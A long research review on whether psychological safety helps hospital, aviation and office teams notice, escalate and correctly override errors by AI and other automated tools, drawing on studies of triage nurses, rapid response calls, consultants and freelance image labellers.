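Teams that were middling at answering questions were best at accepting the AI's good advice while rejecting its bad advice. One strong team ignored too much good advice, and one weak team took too much bad advice. Skill at the job does not seem to guarantee that a team will rely on AI appropriately, so a department cannot assume that its most experienced team needs the least help with a new tool.

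Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, review experiments in which adding an AI made human members communicate less. In one set of simulated drone missions, teams with an AI member offered and requested less information than all-human teams. In a video game, people put in less effort after an AI replaced a human teammate, especially in teams of low or medium skill. If these results carry over to ordinary work, an automated system could weaken the exchange of information that might help a team catch the system's errors. However, some experiments in this field used people disguised as AI, and Schmutz and colleagues doubt that many of the AI "teammates" were more than tools.

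### Nurses misled by predictions

The largest recent experiment on the problem tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses individually. Each participant reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They saw the patient's data alone, with an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, with AI notes pointing out relevant data, or with both. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

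Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading.

Concern can fall by more than 100 percent because the researchers measured the change against the gap between participants' ratings of emergencies and other cases when they worked without AI. If that gap was three points, a 100 percent drop means that a misleading prediction lowered their concern for an emergency by three points, to the level of an ordinary case.

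The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses found easy without it, so nurses should have been ideally placed to catch its mistakes there. But when participants saw the misleading prediction, they got those cases wrong too. The notes did not prevent this, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away", according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

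Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants could not reliably tell when the predictions were wrong, and the researchers do not blame laziness or a decision to leave the work to the AI. This result is the strongest challenge to the hope that psychological safety will improve error detection, because a nurse who is convinced that her patient is stable has no doubt to voice, however kindly her colleagues would receive it. A colleague who formed a view before seeing the red bar might help. Psychological safety would then matter, because that colleague would have to contradict both the nurse and the software.

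Most of the participants were students, and experience may give some protection. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors gave the wrong answer 66 percent of the time and the online participants 75.5 percent. Some of these answers would have been wrong without AI, but both error rates were significantly higher with it. When the AI also gave written reasoning, error rates rose further and the tutors lost their advantage.

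People did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where reviewers used an AI assistant to check whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant does not respond. They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and the gains from correct recommendations outweighed the losses. One likely reason is that a reviewer can check a legal requirement against the documents, whereas a nurse predicting an emergency cannot check the prediction until the patient gets worse.

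AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision, may be harder to check than either. Someone who asks an agent to summarize a patient's history may receive a fluent summary that does not mention a record the agent could not open. The reader would have to notice that something was missing with no sign of it on the page, and Skitka's training did not reduce failures of this kind.

### What a direct test would need

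None of these experiments both varied psychological safety and planted errors in an automated system. Skitka's and Cymek's planted errors and Bienefeld's recorded who spoke up, but none did both while also measuring how safe the team felt. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI tools that act with some independence, found no study of how hospitals handle accountability or redress after an AI-related error. The *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* advises hospitals to let nurses report AI malfunctions and override wrong recommendations without fear of repercussions. This advice is sensible, but no experiment shows that nurses would notice more errors if hospitals followed it.

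A direct test would randomly assign teams to a leader who invites doubts or one who does not, confirm with a questionnaire that the teams feel differently about speaking up, and give all of them a tool with deliberately planted errors. It would also have to separate noticing from speaking, for example by having each member privately write down any concern about a case before the team discusses it. Suppose the tool makes 20 errors. If members of both kinds of team privately note 8, but teams with the inviting leader mention 7 aloud and the others mention 3, safety has changed only whether people report the errors they notice. If members of teams with the inviting leader privately note 12 and the others note 8, safety has increased the number of errors people notice.

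Writing down concerns would itself encourage people to look for errors, so some teams should skip that step to show its effect. The experiment would also need many teams. If teams catch an average of 40 percent of 10 planted errors, and their true detection rates vary by about 15 percentage points, detecting an improvement to 50 percent would take about 75 teams of each kind. Bienefeld and colleagues had 45 teams in all, which required bringing 180 intensive-care staff into a simulator.

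## Does psychological safety make people quicker to escalate a problem?

People seem more willing to raise a problem as it happens when the person in charge invites them to speak up. In one randomized experiment, 82 percent of medical students challenged a surgeon's wrong instruction after he had encouraged their opinions, compared with 30 percent after he had discouraged them. But that experiment did not measure psychological safety, and none of the nine studies that Montgomery and colleagues reviewed measured how often or how fast staff escalated.

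Most evidence on escalation comes from hospital wards, where staff often do not call for help even when a patient's warning score is high enough to require it. Some are afraid to call, but many others think they have the situation under control, and it is less clear that psychological safety would change their minds.

### From a warning score to a call for help

An early-warning score is a simple tool for spotting patients who are getting worse. A nurse measures vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, gives points for each abnormal reading and adds them up. *Developing a sociocultural framework of compliance* explains that when the total reaches a set threshold, the nurse has to start an escalation, with actions and response times that depend on the score. At the highest scores, the nurse calls a team of specialists, often known as a rapid response team, which must come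 and treat the patient.

At one Danish hospital, staff had fully followed this protocol in 12 of 144 cases (8 percent) that ended in a serious adverse event, such as a cardiac arrest or an unexpected death (*Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score*). In 81 percent of the cases, they had taken measurements late. These figures probably understate how often staff follow the protocol, because patients whose nurses called in time were less likely to have an adverse event and so be included in the sample.

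*Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies. In nine of them, calls to the rapid response team were late or never made for 21.4 to 57 percent of patients who met the calling criteria, with delays from 15 minutes to 24 hours. Six of those nine studies also linked late or missed calls to more deaths, and the table gives figures from three of the six.

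| Patients whose call was delayed | Died after a delayed call | Died after a timely call |
|---|---|---|
| 21.4% | 61.8% (within 30 days) | 41.9% |
| 24.6% | 34.7% (in hospital) | 21.2% |
| 57% | 15% (in hospital) | 8% |

Delay may not have caused all of these extra deaths. A frail patient whose readings have been abnormal for days may both get a late call and be more likely to die. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores*, a systematic review, found that the apparent fall in deaths after hospitals adopted one widely used score came from before-and-after studies with no comparison group. The more rigorous cluster-randomized evidence showed no improvement. Earlier calls probably save some patients, but the table doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many.

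The process can break down at any of three stages, when staff detect a problem, record it or act on it (*Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*). One study in Difonzo's review shows why it helps to separate them. Wards with automated monitors recorded vital signs much more completely than ordinary wards (96 percent against 74 percent), yet failure to call was more common on the monitored wards (81 percent against 53 percent). Part of this difference arises because researchers count a failure only when the chart shows that a patient met the criteria, and the monitors put more abnormal readings on the chart. Even so, better monitoring did not ensure that someone called.

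Between noticing and calling there is also a judgment about whether the patient needs help:

calls = patients who meet the criteria × share noticed × share judged to need help × share of those for whom someone calls

Suppose 100 patients meet the criteria for calling the team. Nurses notice 80 of them, think 50 need the team, and call for 35. If psychological safety removed all reluctance to call, the nurses would call for 50, and the other 50 patients would still get no call. Psychological safety could also improve the earlier steps, for example if a nurse felt free to ask a colleague for a second opinion, but that effect is less certain.

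### Why staff do not call

Difonzo describes a study of missed calls in which staff had often recognized the criteria and were worried, but did not call. In 51.8 percent of cases they believed they had the situation under control, and in 14 percent they thought their experience made a call unnecessary.

These answers suggest that many people stay silent because they think they can cope. But it is also easier to tell a researcher that the problem was under control than to admit being afraid of the senior physician.

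Comparing professions gives better evidence that fear only partly explains delays. In one study, physicians delayed 29.2 percent of their calls to rapid response teams and nurses delayed 17.6 percent. Physicians have more authority than nurses, and they may also feel safer. In a survey of rehabilitation staff, physicians rated the ease of speaking up in their workplace at 5.8 and nurses at 4.8 (*Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*). The two studies covered different hospitals, so the comparison is loose. Calling a rapid response team means admitting a need for help, which may be harder for physicians because others expect them to cope.

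Rank does discourage nurses from escalating. In one survey of Canadian nurses, 75.9 percent would alert the responsible physician before calling the team, and 15.4 percent cited fear of criticism. In another study, 62 percent of nurses named the covering physician as the main barrier. These nurses were reluctant to call even though the protocol lets them do so without that physician's permission.

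O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues (2021), in *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, combined 18 interview and focus-group studies with 599 participants. Ward physicians had scolded nurses for going over their heads, and one participant recalled the reaction as "how dare you call a rapid response on my patient". Fear of a reprimand or of looking stupid appeared in seven of the studies, and hierarchy appeared as a barrier in eight. These counts show that the problem is widespread, but they don't measure how many calls it prevents. At a workshop on AI risk, Edmondson named another barrier, the fear of being seen as negative (National Academies).

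Self-doubt is hard to separate from fear. One Australian nurse in O'Neill and colleagues' review asked herself, "Am I over-reacting here?" She might have called for help anyway if a false alarm would have had no consequences for her. Where colleagues ridicule false alarms, a nurse has to be nearly certain before she calls, and the signs that a patient is deteriorating are rarely that clear. Psychological safety should help most in these uncertain cases, because it makes the consequences of being wrong less serious for the nurse.

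Staff also stop calling when calls go badly. In eight of the studies, the response team had reacted negatively or failed to respond. Some team members asked nurses why they had called, and one nurse said a colleague who "gets attitude" from the team does not want to call again. By contrast, a nurse in *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement* felt "listened to and safe" after a doctor promised to come soon.

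People who feel safe may still think that speaking up is pointless. In a survey of 474 Malaysian health workers, psychological safety averaged 5.16, but resignation about speaking up averaged 4.14, near the middle of what is normally a seven-point scale (*What inhibits "speaking up" for patient safety among healthcare workers?*). Managers can reduce resignation by acting on what people tell them, which is different from responding kindly.

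Workload also hinders escalation. Eight of the studies in O'Neill and colleagues' review described staff shortages that made it hard to take the measurements. Other departures from protocol are sensible. Patients with chronic lung disease may have abnormal readings every day, and *Exploring modifications to rapid response systems in Norwegian hospital units* describes wards that set their own monitoring schedules for particular patients. A ward that escalated every high score would make many useless calls, so low compliance does not always mean that staff are reluctant to speak up.

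Some people report a problem formally instead of raising it on the spot. South Korean nurses in one study mainly used the official reporting system and seldom spoke up directly (*South Korean Nurses' Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety*).

### What happens when a leader invites doubts

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) gives the clearest evidence that a leader's behavior affects whether people escalate a problem as it happens. Researchers used a surgical simulator to teach 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. By random assignment, the surgeon either encouraged the student with remarks such as "Your opinion is important" or discouraged questions with remarks such as "Do what I say." Later, he told the student to cut without burning.

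Students counted as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. Of the 28 encouraged students, 23 spoke up, compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged ones. The gap is 52 percentage points (approximate 95 percent confidence interval 30 to 75), and even the low end of that range is a large effect.

All the students had learned the correct order, so the two groups were probably about equally able to spot the mistake. But a few sentences from a stranger differ from a belief that a team has formed over months, and the researchers did not ask the students how safe they felt. Some discouraged students may also have obeyed because the surgeon seemed sure of himself rather than because they feared his reaction.

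In that experiment, a student who spoke up was contradicting the person who made the mistake. A nurse who doubts an AI ranking usually has to contradict someone who accepted it. The result may carry over if that person is her superior, but nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with an automated tool. Training people to speak up has had mixed results in simulations, with one program improving behavior and another producing no significant change (*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*).

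Nadine Bienefeld, who led the ventilator study, and Gudela Grote surveyed 1,751 airline crew members for *Silence That May Kill* (2012). Crew members said they had stayed silent in half of the situations where they could have spoken up. Captains were silent least often, and first officers and pursers (senior cabin crew) most often. The main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure. The figures are based on crew members' memories, but they suggest that silence persists even in an industry that has spent decades training its crews to speak up.

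The captains' behavior does not necessarily contradict the finding that physicians call for help later than nurses do. A captain who speaks up is usually correcting someone junior, which high rank makes easier. But high rank may make it harder for a physician to call a rapid response team, because that means asking outsiders to take over. An organization that introduces an AI tool will need juniors to be able to question the tool and seniors to be able to admit that it misled them.

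Speaking up may also be hardest when it matters most. In a study of operating theatres, staff's average ratings of the ease of speaking up ranged from 5.8 to 6.3 out of 7. Anesthesia providers and circulators, who support the team from outside the sterile area, gave lower ratings during more difficult operations (*Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*). A questionnaire about how safe a team usually feels could miss this difference.

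### When the tool may be wrong

When a patient's warning score crosses the threshold, the nurse can justify her call to an irritated physician by saying that the protocol requires it. O'Neill and colleagues list this "license to escalate" among the things that help nurses call. The intensive-care teams Bienefeld studied likewise challenged each other more readily after consulting the ventilator.

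Staff lose that cover when the tool has missed the problem. In many hospitals, they may also call the team simply because they are worried about a patient. Such a call is the closest parallel on hospital wards to doubting an AI that has ranked a sick patient too low, because the nurse has only her own judgment to justify it. In one survey that Difonzo cites, 56 percent of nurses said they would call for a patient who worried them but had normal vital signs. In the Canadian survey, 48 percent said they would call for a patient they were concerned about. The evidence on error reporting suggests that fewer would actually do so.

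*A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* describes systems that alert senior staff or the response team directly, so escalation no longer depends on the nurse at the bedside. When the system detects the deterioration, a nurse's fear of speaking up can't delay the alert. When the system misses it, the nurse may find it harder to escalate than before, because colleagues who are used to automatic alerts may assume that no alert means the patient is stable.

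Overriding a tool can also expose a clinician to legal blame. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more leniently than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, participants showed no similar leniency toward physicians who rejected it and gave standard care.

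In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues found that mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too.

In both experiments, members of the public judged invented cases. Neither experiment involved nurses, and hospital managers or a real court might judge differently. But the results give clinicians a reason, unrelated to their colleagues, to be wary of disagreeing with a tool. A nurse on an entirely welcoming team could still reasonably worry about how an override would look in court. Little offsets this worry, because an override that prevents harm seldom leads to an inquiry.

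A written record can make people more or less willing to escalate a problem. Junior nursing staff in Singapore wanted a place to document that they had told the nurse in charge about a deteriorating patient, because they feared they would otherwise be blamed if the senior nurse did nothing. A log that shows who raised a doubt and who ignored it could protect people in the same way, but a log that shows who overrode a tool might frighten them.

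### What a legal duty adds

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that identifies a serious incident must inform the maker and the authorities, and the maker generally has 15 days to report it. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as triage.

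Liu and colleagues observed that detecting an error does little good if nobody is allowed to pause the system, and Article 26 obliges the hospital to give somebody that authority. A formal oversight role also gives a nurse a ready answer when a colleague asks why she is interfering.

The duty to report is narrower. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. If the triage nurse notices that the AI has ranked the man with the label in his record too low, and the physician sees him in time, there is no serious incident to report. The duty therefore covers cases in which escalation failed but not most of those in which it worked, although hospitals could learn from both.

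Many hospitals already require staff to call the response team when a patient reaches a given score, but adherence remains inconsistent (*A Bridge Between Cultures for Better Patient Care*). Such a requirement can also lead people to call mainly to protect themselves. Junior doctors in Ireland complained that some nurses used the score to summon a doctor and then "wash their hands" of the patient. Similarly, someone overseeing an AI system could satisfy an escalation rule by flagging every doubtful case without examining any of them, leaving the physician to do all the checking.

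Staff can become quicker to escalate under an existing rule. In one study in Difonzo's review, staff delayed 40.3 percent of calls in an early group of patients and 22 percent in a group treated five years after the rapid response system began. Psychological safety may have grown as nurses found that the team came when they called. Staff may also have become more familiar with the criteria. The study did not measure which of these made the difference.

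## Does psychological safety lead to better-judged reliance on automated tools?

People who feel psychologically safer are somewhat more likely to use AI tools and to say they want to keep using them. But nobody seems to have directly tested whether they are also better at judging when to follow a tool's advice.

Studies often blur three outcomes. Willingness to use a tool is an attitude or intention that people report in a questionnaire. Amount of use is how often or how long they use it. Calibrated reliance means accepting the tool's right outputs and overriding its wrong ones. One triage nurse may like an AI tool, consult it for every patient and accept every ranking, including the wrong ones. Another may dislike it, consult it twice a shift and catch its mistake both times. The first nurse would score higher on willingness and amount of use, despite relying on the tool with worse calibration.

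### Consultants who try AI tools

In the largest survey on the question, Reich and colleagues studied 2,257 employees of a consulting firm, of whom 1,256 (55.7 percent) said they used AI tools in their regular workflow. Each additional point of psychological safety was associated with 30 percent higher odds of reporting this use (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 49 percent).

The length of the safety scale is unclear, so differences in safety scores are easier to interpret in standard deviations than in points. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.61 and the coefficient was 0.259 per point, so an employee one standard deviation above another had e^(0.259 × 0.61), or 1.17, times the odds of using AI. Odds 17 percent higher would raise the share of users from 55.7 to about 59.5 percent. Rank made a bigger difference, with 70 percent of directors using AI compared with 50 percent of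 consultants.

Reich and colleagues also expected employees who felt safer to use AI more often and to have used it for longer. Among existing users, neither link was significant. Each additional point of psychological safety was associated with an increase of 0.08 steps on a six-step frequency scale. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.18 steps, so a large effect is unlikely, though the study could have missed a smaller one. If a safe climate persuades hesitant people to try AI, they will probably use it lightly at first, which would lower the average among users who feel safe.

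The finding about who uses AI depends on one yes-or-no question. An employee who feels unsafe might use a chatbot every day and still answer no in a survey run at work. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites research in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake. Part of the 17 percent may therefore reflect willingness to admit using AI rather than actual use, much as a count of error reports partly reflects willingness to report.

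The survey also did not account for how useful employees found AI or how confident they were with it. Four of the six authors work for technology companies (Avanade, Kyndryl and FieldPal.ai), which have a commercial interest in wider use of AI. The authors did publish the two results that went against their predictions.

### Nurses and teachers who intend to keep using them

Jiang and colleagues measured willingness to use AI among 162 Shanghai triage nurses, all of whom had used their hospitals' AI tool for at least three months. With other factors held constant, nurses who scored one standard deviation higher on psychological safety had attitudes to the tool that were 0.401 standard deviations more favorable (95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.51). Nurses whose attitudes were one standard deviation more favorable scored 0.629 standard deviations higher on intention to use the tool.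 Multiplying the two figures gives 0.25, a modest link between psychological safety and intention through attitude.

Psychological safety mattered about as much for attitude as two features of the tool did: how well it fitted the nurses' work (coefficient 0.483) and how understandable its reasons were (0.385). Same-source bias could have inflated all of these figures.

These results don't show how well the nurses caught the tool's errors, partly because the safety score combines feeling safe to use the tool with feeling safe to question it. One nurse may like the tool because she feels free to ignore it when she disagrees. Another may like it because nobody will blame her for following it. Both would score high on safety, attitude and intention, but the second nurse is more likely to follow a wrong ranking. Jiang and colleagues collected no data on overrides or accuracy, and they recommend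 that future studies add system logs and triage outcomes.

Reich and colleagues report that Shen, Qiu and Wang (2025) found that teachers with more psychological safety were more likely to intend to keep using AI in the classroom. This seems to conflict with the consulting survey, in which safety did not predict how much people used AI once they had started.

Reich and colleagues suggest that teachers work under more scrutiny than consultants. Parents may question AI-assisted grading, for example, so using AI could remain risky for a teacher long after it has become routine for a consultant. This is plausible, but neither study compared people whose AI use was visible with people whose use was private. Reich and colleagues also point out that Shen and colleagues' model included trust, which may explain some continued use that safety does not. This doesn't account for the difference, because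 trust and safety usually overlap. Adding trust to a model would therefore tend to shrink the link with safety, and Shen and colleagues still found one.

Their remaining explanation is the most convincing. The teachers reported what they intended to do, whereas the consultants reported what they did, and people often fail to act on their intentions. The Shanghai nurses also reported intentions, and their answers showed the same link as the teachers'. The studies may therefore not conflict, since psychological safety could make people more favorable to a tool without much affecting how heavily they use it.

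Continued use can also be a sign of over-reliance. In *Exploring psychological pathways to pedagogical AI overreliance*, Wang, Zou and Du (2026) surveyed 1,457 Chinese teachers and interviewed 16 of them to study how AI use can develop into over-reliance. Teachers who found AI useful, reliable and good at reducing their workload generally trusted it more and felt more attached to it. Researchers who treat continued use as a success would count teachers who were becoming over-reliant as successes.

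### What adoption figures leave out

Software developers who use AI do not always check its output thoroughly. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey of 116 developers, of whom only 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. All but one had accepted AI code that was later found to contain a subtle bug. How carefully developers read the code was related to every bad outcome in the survey. Only 21 percent used peer review to check AI code, although that is the kind of checking in which colleagues' reactions matter most.

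People may follow a tool's advice even when they doubt it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment mostly with nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied more on correct than on incorrect advice and mostly kept to their own judgment. The dermatologists may have done better because they were specialists classifying images in their own field. A questionnaire on attitudes, like the one in Shanghai, cannot show what nurses do when the tool is wrong.

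In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, the standard is whether people's reliance changes with the quality of the advice. By that standard, more use could be an improvement or a decline. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, and each AI user receives 100 outputs a month, six of them wrong. The firm then improves its climate enough to raise the share of users from 55.7 to 59.5 percent, the difference associated with one standard deviation in the consulting survey.

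| | Users | Wrong outputs | Share caught | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 557 | 3,342 | 40% | 2,005 |
| After, if people question AI more | 595 | 3,570 | 50% | 1,785 |
| After, if checking stays the same | 595 | 3,570 | 40% | 2,142 |
| After, if people check less | 595 | 3,570 | 30% | 2,499 |

A survey like Reich and colleagues' would give the same results in all three "after" cases. Even if employees check as carefully as before, the firm accepts 137 more wrong outputs a month because more people use AI. It also receives more correct outputs, so it could still be better off. Employees would have to catch about 44 percent of wrong outputs instead of 40 percent to keep accepted errors from rising.

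### How fear of being judged affects reliance

Almog's field experiment gives the best evidence that interpersonal risk changes how people use a tool's advice. It varied whether someone with influence over the participants' prospects could see how much they relied on AI. However, it did not measure psychological safety, and the participants worked alone.

Almog hired 450 freelance workers to sort blurred images into categories such as cat or truck. After answering, workers saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85 percent of the time, and they could switch to it. An HR specialist then scored the workers, who had been told that the scores would influence who got a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw how accurate each worker was and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

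When workers' reliance on AI was visible rather than private, they switched in 26.2 percent of rounds instead of 30.5 percent, and their final accuracy was 76.4 percent instead of 79.1 percent. They knew the specialist had been told to consider only how accurate they would be in the same task with the same AI, so they were harming their own chances.

Fear of being judged made the workers whose reliance was visible follow the AI less, but it did not make them more selective about when to follow it. Almog simulated the other workers, whose reliance was not visible, randomly rejecting 14 percent of the recommendations they had accepted. In the simulation, their gain in accuracy from the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by the workers whose reliance was visible.

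A second experiment removed the financial stakes of making a good impression. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people did a similar task and then joined a short video call to learn whether they had earned a bonus. Half of them knew that the researcher on the call would also compare their use of AI with other people's. This half switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often than the other half, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. The worst they risked was a moment of embarrassment in front of a stranger, so the experiment comes close to isolating interpersonal risk.

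#### A rule for when to switch

Almog explains the result with a simple model. Let p be the probability that the worker's first answer is right, as she sees it, and let κ be the probability that the AI's answer is right. When they disagree, she will be right most often if she

switches when p < κ

If she expects people to think less of her for using the AI, she instead

switches when p < κ − λ

where λ is the penalty she expects, measured in accuracy. In the experiment, κ was .85. If λ were .10, a worker who was 80 percent sure of her answer would keep it, although the AI was more likely to be right.

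The penalty can also fall on people who disagree with the tool, which makes λ negative. At λ = −.10, the worker would switch even if she were 90 percent sure of her own answer. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe a physician who judges a patient's thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If she overrides the tool, she has to document and justify her decision and reassure the patient, but accepting its output may lead to a needless biopsy.

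This gives the strongest theoretical argument that psychological safety improves reliance. When a team doesn't think less of its members for following or overriding a tool, λ moves closer to zero, whether it was positive or negative, and their decisions become more accurate. On this view, whether psychological safety makes people use a tool more or less depends on whether their colleagues had disapproved of following it or of overriding it.

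But the model assumes that people know how likely they and the tool are to be right. In the definition Raees and Papangelis use, appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect and then acting on the difference. A smaller penalty helps people act, but it would have done little for the nursing students in Morey and colleagues' experiment, who could not reliably tell when the AI's predictions were wrong. Seth and Edmondson (2026), in *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, argue that AI errors undermine people's confidence in their own judgment as well as in the tool, which would make both p and κ harder to estimate. A team that discusses the tool's past mistakes could make better estimates, but their article offers no data.

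Removing fear can also reduce accuracy. If people followed a tool more without becoming more selective, they would make more mistakes on any kinds of case it handled worse than they did. The workers in Almog's study did better when they followed the AI more, because it was right 85 percent of the time and their own first answers were right only 55 percent.

Almog's second paper cites a more encouraging example from real teams. Grimon and Mills (2025) studied child-protection workers who decided whether to investigate a reported family. Managers encouraged the workers to consult an AI tool in team meetings, and the workers learned in training which facts they had that the tool lacked. Their decisions improved. Almog suggests that this approach may have reduced the stigma of using the tool, but the training could explain the improvement just as well.

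### Could a safe team check less?

A safe climate might also make people more likely to use a tool without checking it. If very high safety harms routine work, as *The limits of psychological safety* suggests, it might make people less careful when they check the hundredth AI ranking of a shift. The lower motivation that Deng and colleagues reported could also make them less careful. Neither study looked at automated tools. A nurse who is sure that nobody will blame her for following the AI may also have less reason to check the patient again.

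Another possible mechanism has nothing to do with effort. In a team that speaks up readily, silence is reassuring. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the triage tool has a fault. In a guarded team, there is a 30 percent chance that someone would have noticed a fault and mentioned it, and in an open team the chance is 90 percent. If nobody has said anything, the chance of a fault is

(.10 × .70) / (.10 × .70 + .90) = 7.2 percent in the guarded team

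(.10 × .10) / (.10 × .10 + .90) = 1.1 percent in the open team

A nurse in the open team is right to worry less, but only while her colleagues are still checking for faults. If they all relax because they expect someone else to speak up, the chance that anyone notices and mentions a fault might fall to 20 percent. When nobody spoke up, the chance of a fault would then be 8.2 percent, slightly higher than in the guarded team, but everyone would still believe it was about 1 percent. Nobody has tested whether this happens, though it would resemble the loafing in Cymek and colleagues' circuit-board experiment.

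*Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* suggests that teachers are more likely to admit uncertainty, seek a second opinion or escalate an AI-supported judgment when colleagues don't see this as a sign of incompetence. It also warns that leaders send mixed signals when they require careful review but reward speed. A friendly climate may make nurses comfortable skipping checks if their manager praises them for clearing the waiting room quickly, but it may make them comfortable taking the time to check if the manager thanks them for catching a wrong ranking.

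Over-reliance seems most likely in teams where the tool is nearly always right, checking is tedious and nobody can see who skipped it. Those conditions are common with current AI tools, so the risk deserves a proper test, but the evidence that psychological safety increases over-reliance is indirect.

### Studies that come close

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured a team's psychological safety and also scored its acceptance of right advice separately from its acceptance of wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* scored teams of people this way but did not measure their psychological safety. The pilot experiment with nurses scored individuals, and Almog varied fear of judgment but did not study teams. The consulting and triage surveys measured psychological safety but not decision quality.

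The Shanghai hospitals already have much of what such a study would need. Nine departments use the same tool, nurses can override it, and it is connected to hospital records. Researchers would also need reviewers to judge a sample of the tool's rankings so they could tell justified overrides from mistaken ones.

The nurses answered the survey anonymously, which encourages honest answers but prevents researchers from matching a nurse's answers to her overrides. Researchers could ask each nurse only which shift team she belongs to, then compare the team's average psychological safety score with its decisions. This would keep the answers anonymous in all but the smallest teams and let researchers check whether nurses on the same team share a belief about psychological safety.

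## What does introducing automated tools do to psychological safety?

New AI tools probably make some workplaces feel less psychologically safe, mainly because people can be judged for using them. In experiments, people think less of colleagues who use AI, and a survey of South Korean employees found less psychological safety where organizations used more AI. But most of this evidence is about reputation or general workplace climate, not error detection. Nobody seems to have measured a team's psychological safety both before and after a tool arrived, which would be the most direct test.

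Consultants who felt more psychologically safe were more likely to use AI tools. Reich and colleagues took this as a sign that safety encourages adoption, but using the tools, or being left out of using them, could also have changed how safe people felt.

### Employees whose organizations use more AI

Dolan (2025) reports in *Psychological safety mediates link between AI adoption and worker depression* that Byung-Jik Kim, Min-Jik Kim and Julak Lee surveyed 381 employees of South Korean organizations three times over several months. In the first survey, employees rated how far their organization had adopted AI in five areas, such as finance and human resources, and how ethical their leaders were. The second survey measured psychological safety and the third measured depression.

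Employees who reported more AI adoption tended to report less psychological safety in the next survey, and those who reported less safety tended to report more symptoms of depression in the final survey. AI adoption was not directly linked to depression. The link between AI adoption and lower safety was weaker among employees who saw their leaders as ethical, meaning fair, caring and open. Dolan gives the direction of these links but not their size, so it is unclear whether AI adoption matters much compared with other influences on safety.

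Spacing out the surveys reduces same-source bias, because a bad mood on one day cannot affect every answer. But it does not show that AI adoption came before the loss of safety, since the researchers measured safety only once. Organizations where people already feared speaking up might have adopted more AI, perhaps because their managers saw staff mainly as a cost. Suppose AI adoption and safety already correlated −.20 at the first survey, and safety scores correlated .60 from one survey to the next. Adoption would then correlate about −.12 with later safety (−.20 × .60) even if it had no effect. If safety changes as quickly as in the six-week study that Frazier and colleagues cite, where safety scores correlated only .27 over time, that figure would be about −.05. Measuring safety in every survey would show whether adoption predicts a change in it.

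The answers also describe individuals, and a sample spread over many organizations cannot show whether teammates shared the belief. Anxious employees may also notice AI more.

### When each affects the other

Reich and colleagues asked about a person's own use of AI, while Kim and colleagues asked about the organization's. Both results could be right. An employee who feels safe may try a chatbot, and the same employee may feel less safe once the whole firm depends on AI. If safety raises use and use lowers safety, a single survey mixes the two effects:

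use = a × safety + other influences on use

safety = −b × use + other influences on safety

If the other influences vary equally and have nothing to do with each other, the survey will find

correlation = (a − b) / √((1 + a²)(1 + b²))

With a = .30 and b = .20, the correlation is .09, which makes safety look much less important for use than it is. If a and b are equal, the correlation is zero even though both effects are real. If using the tools made people feel safer by the same .20, the correlation would be .47, and safety would look more important than it is. The modest link in the consulting survey could therefore underestimate or overestimate how much safety encourages use.

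Comparisons of error reports have a similar problem. A faulty tool may both give a hospital more errors to report and make its staff more anxious. Someone comparing hospitals could then conclude that low psychological safety leads people to report more.

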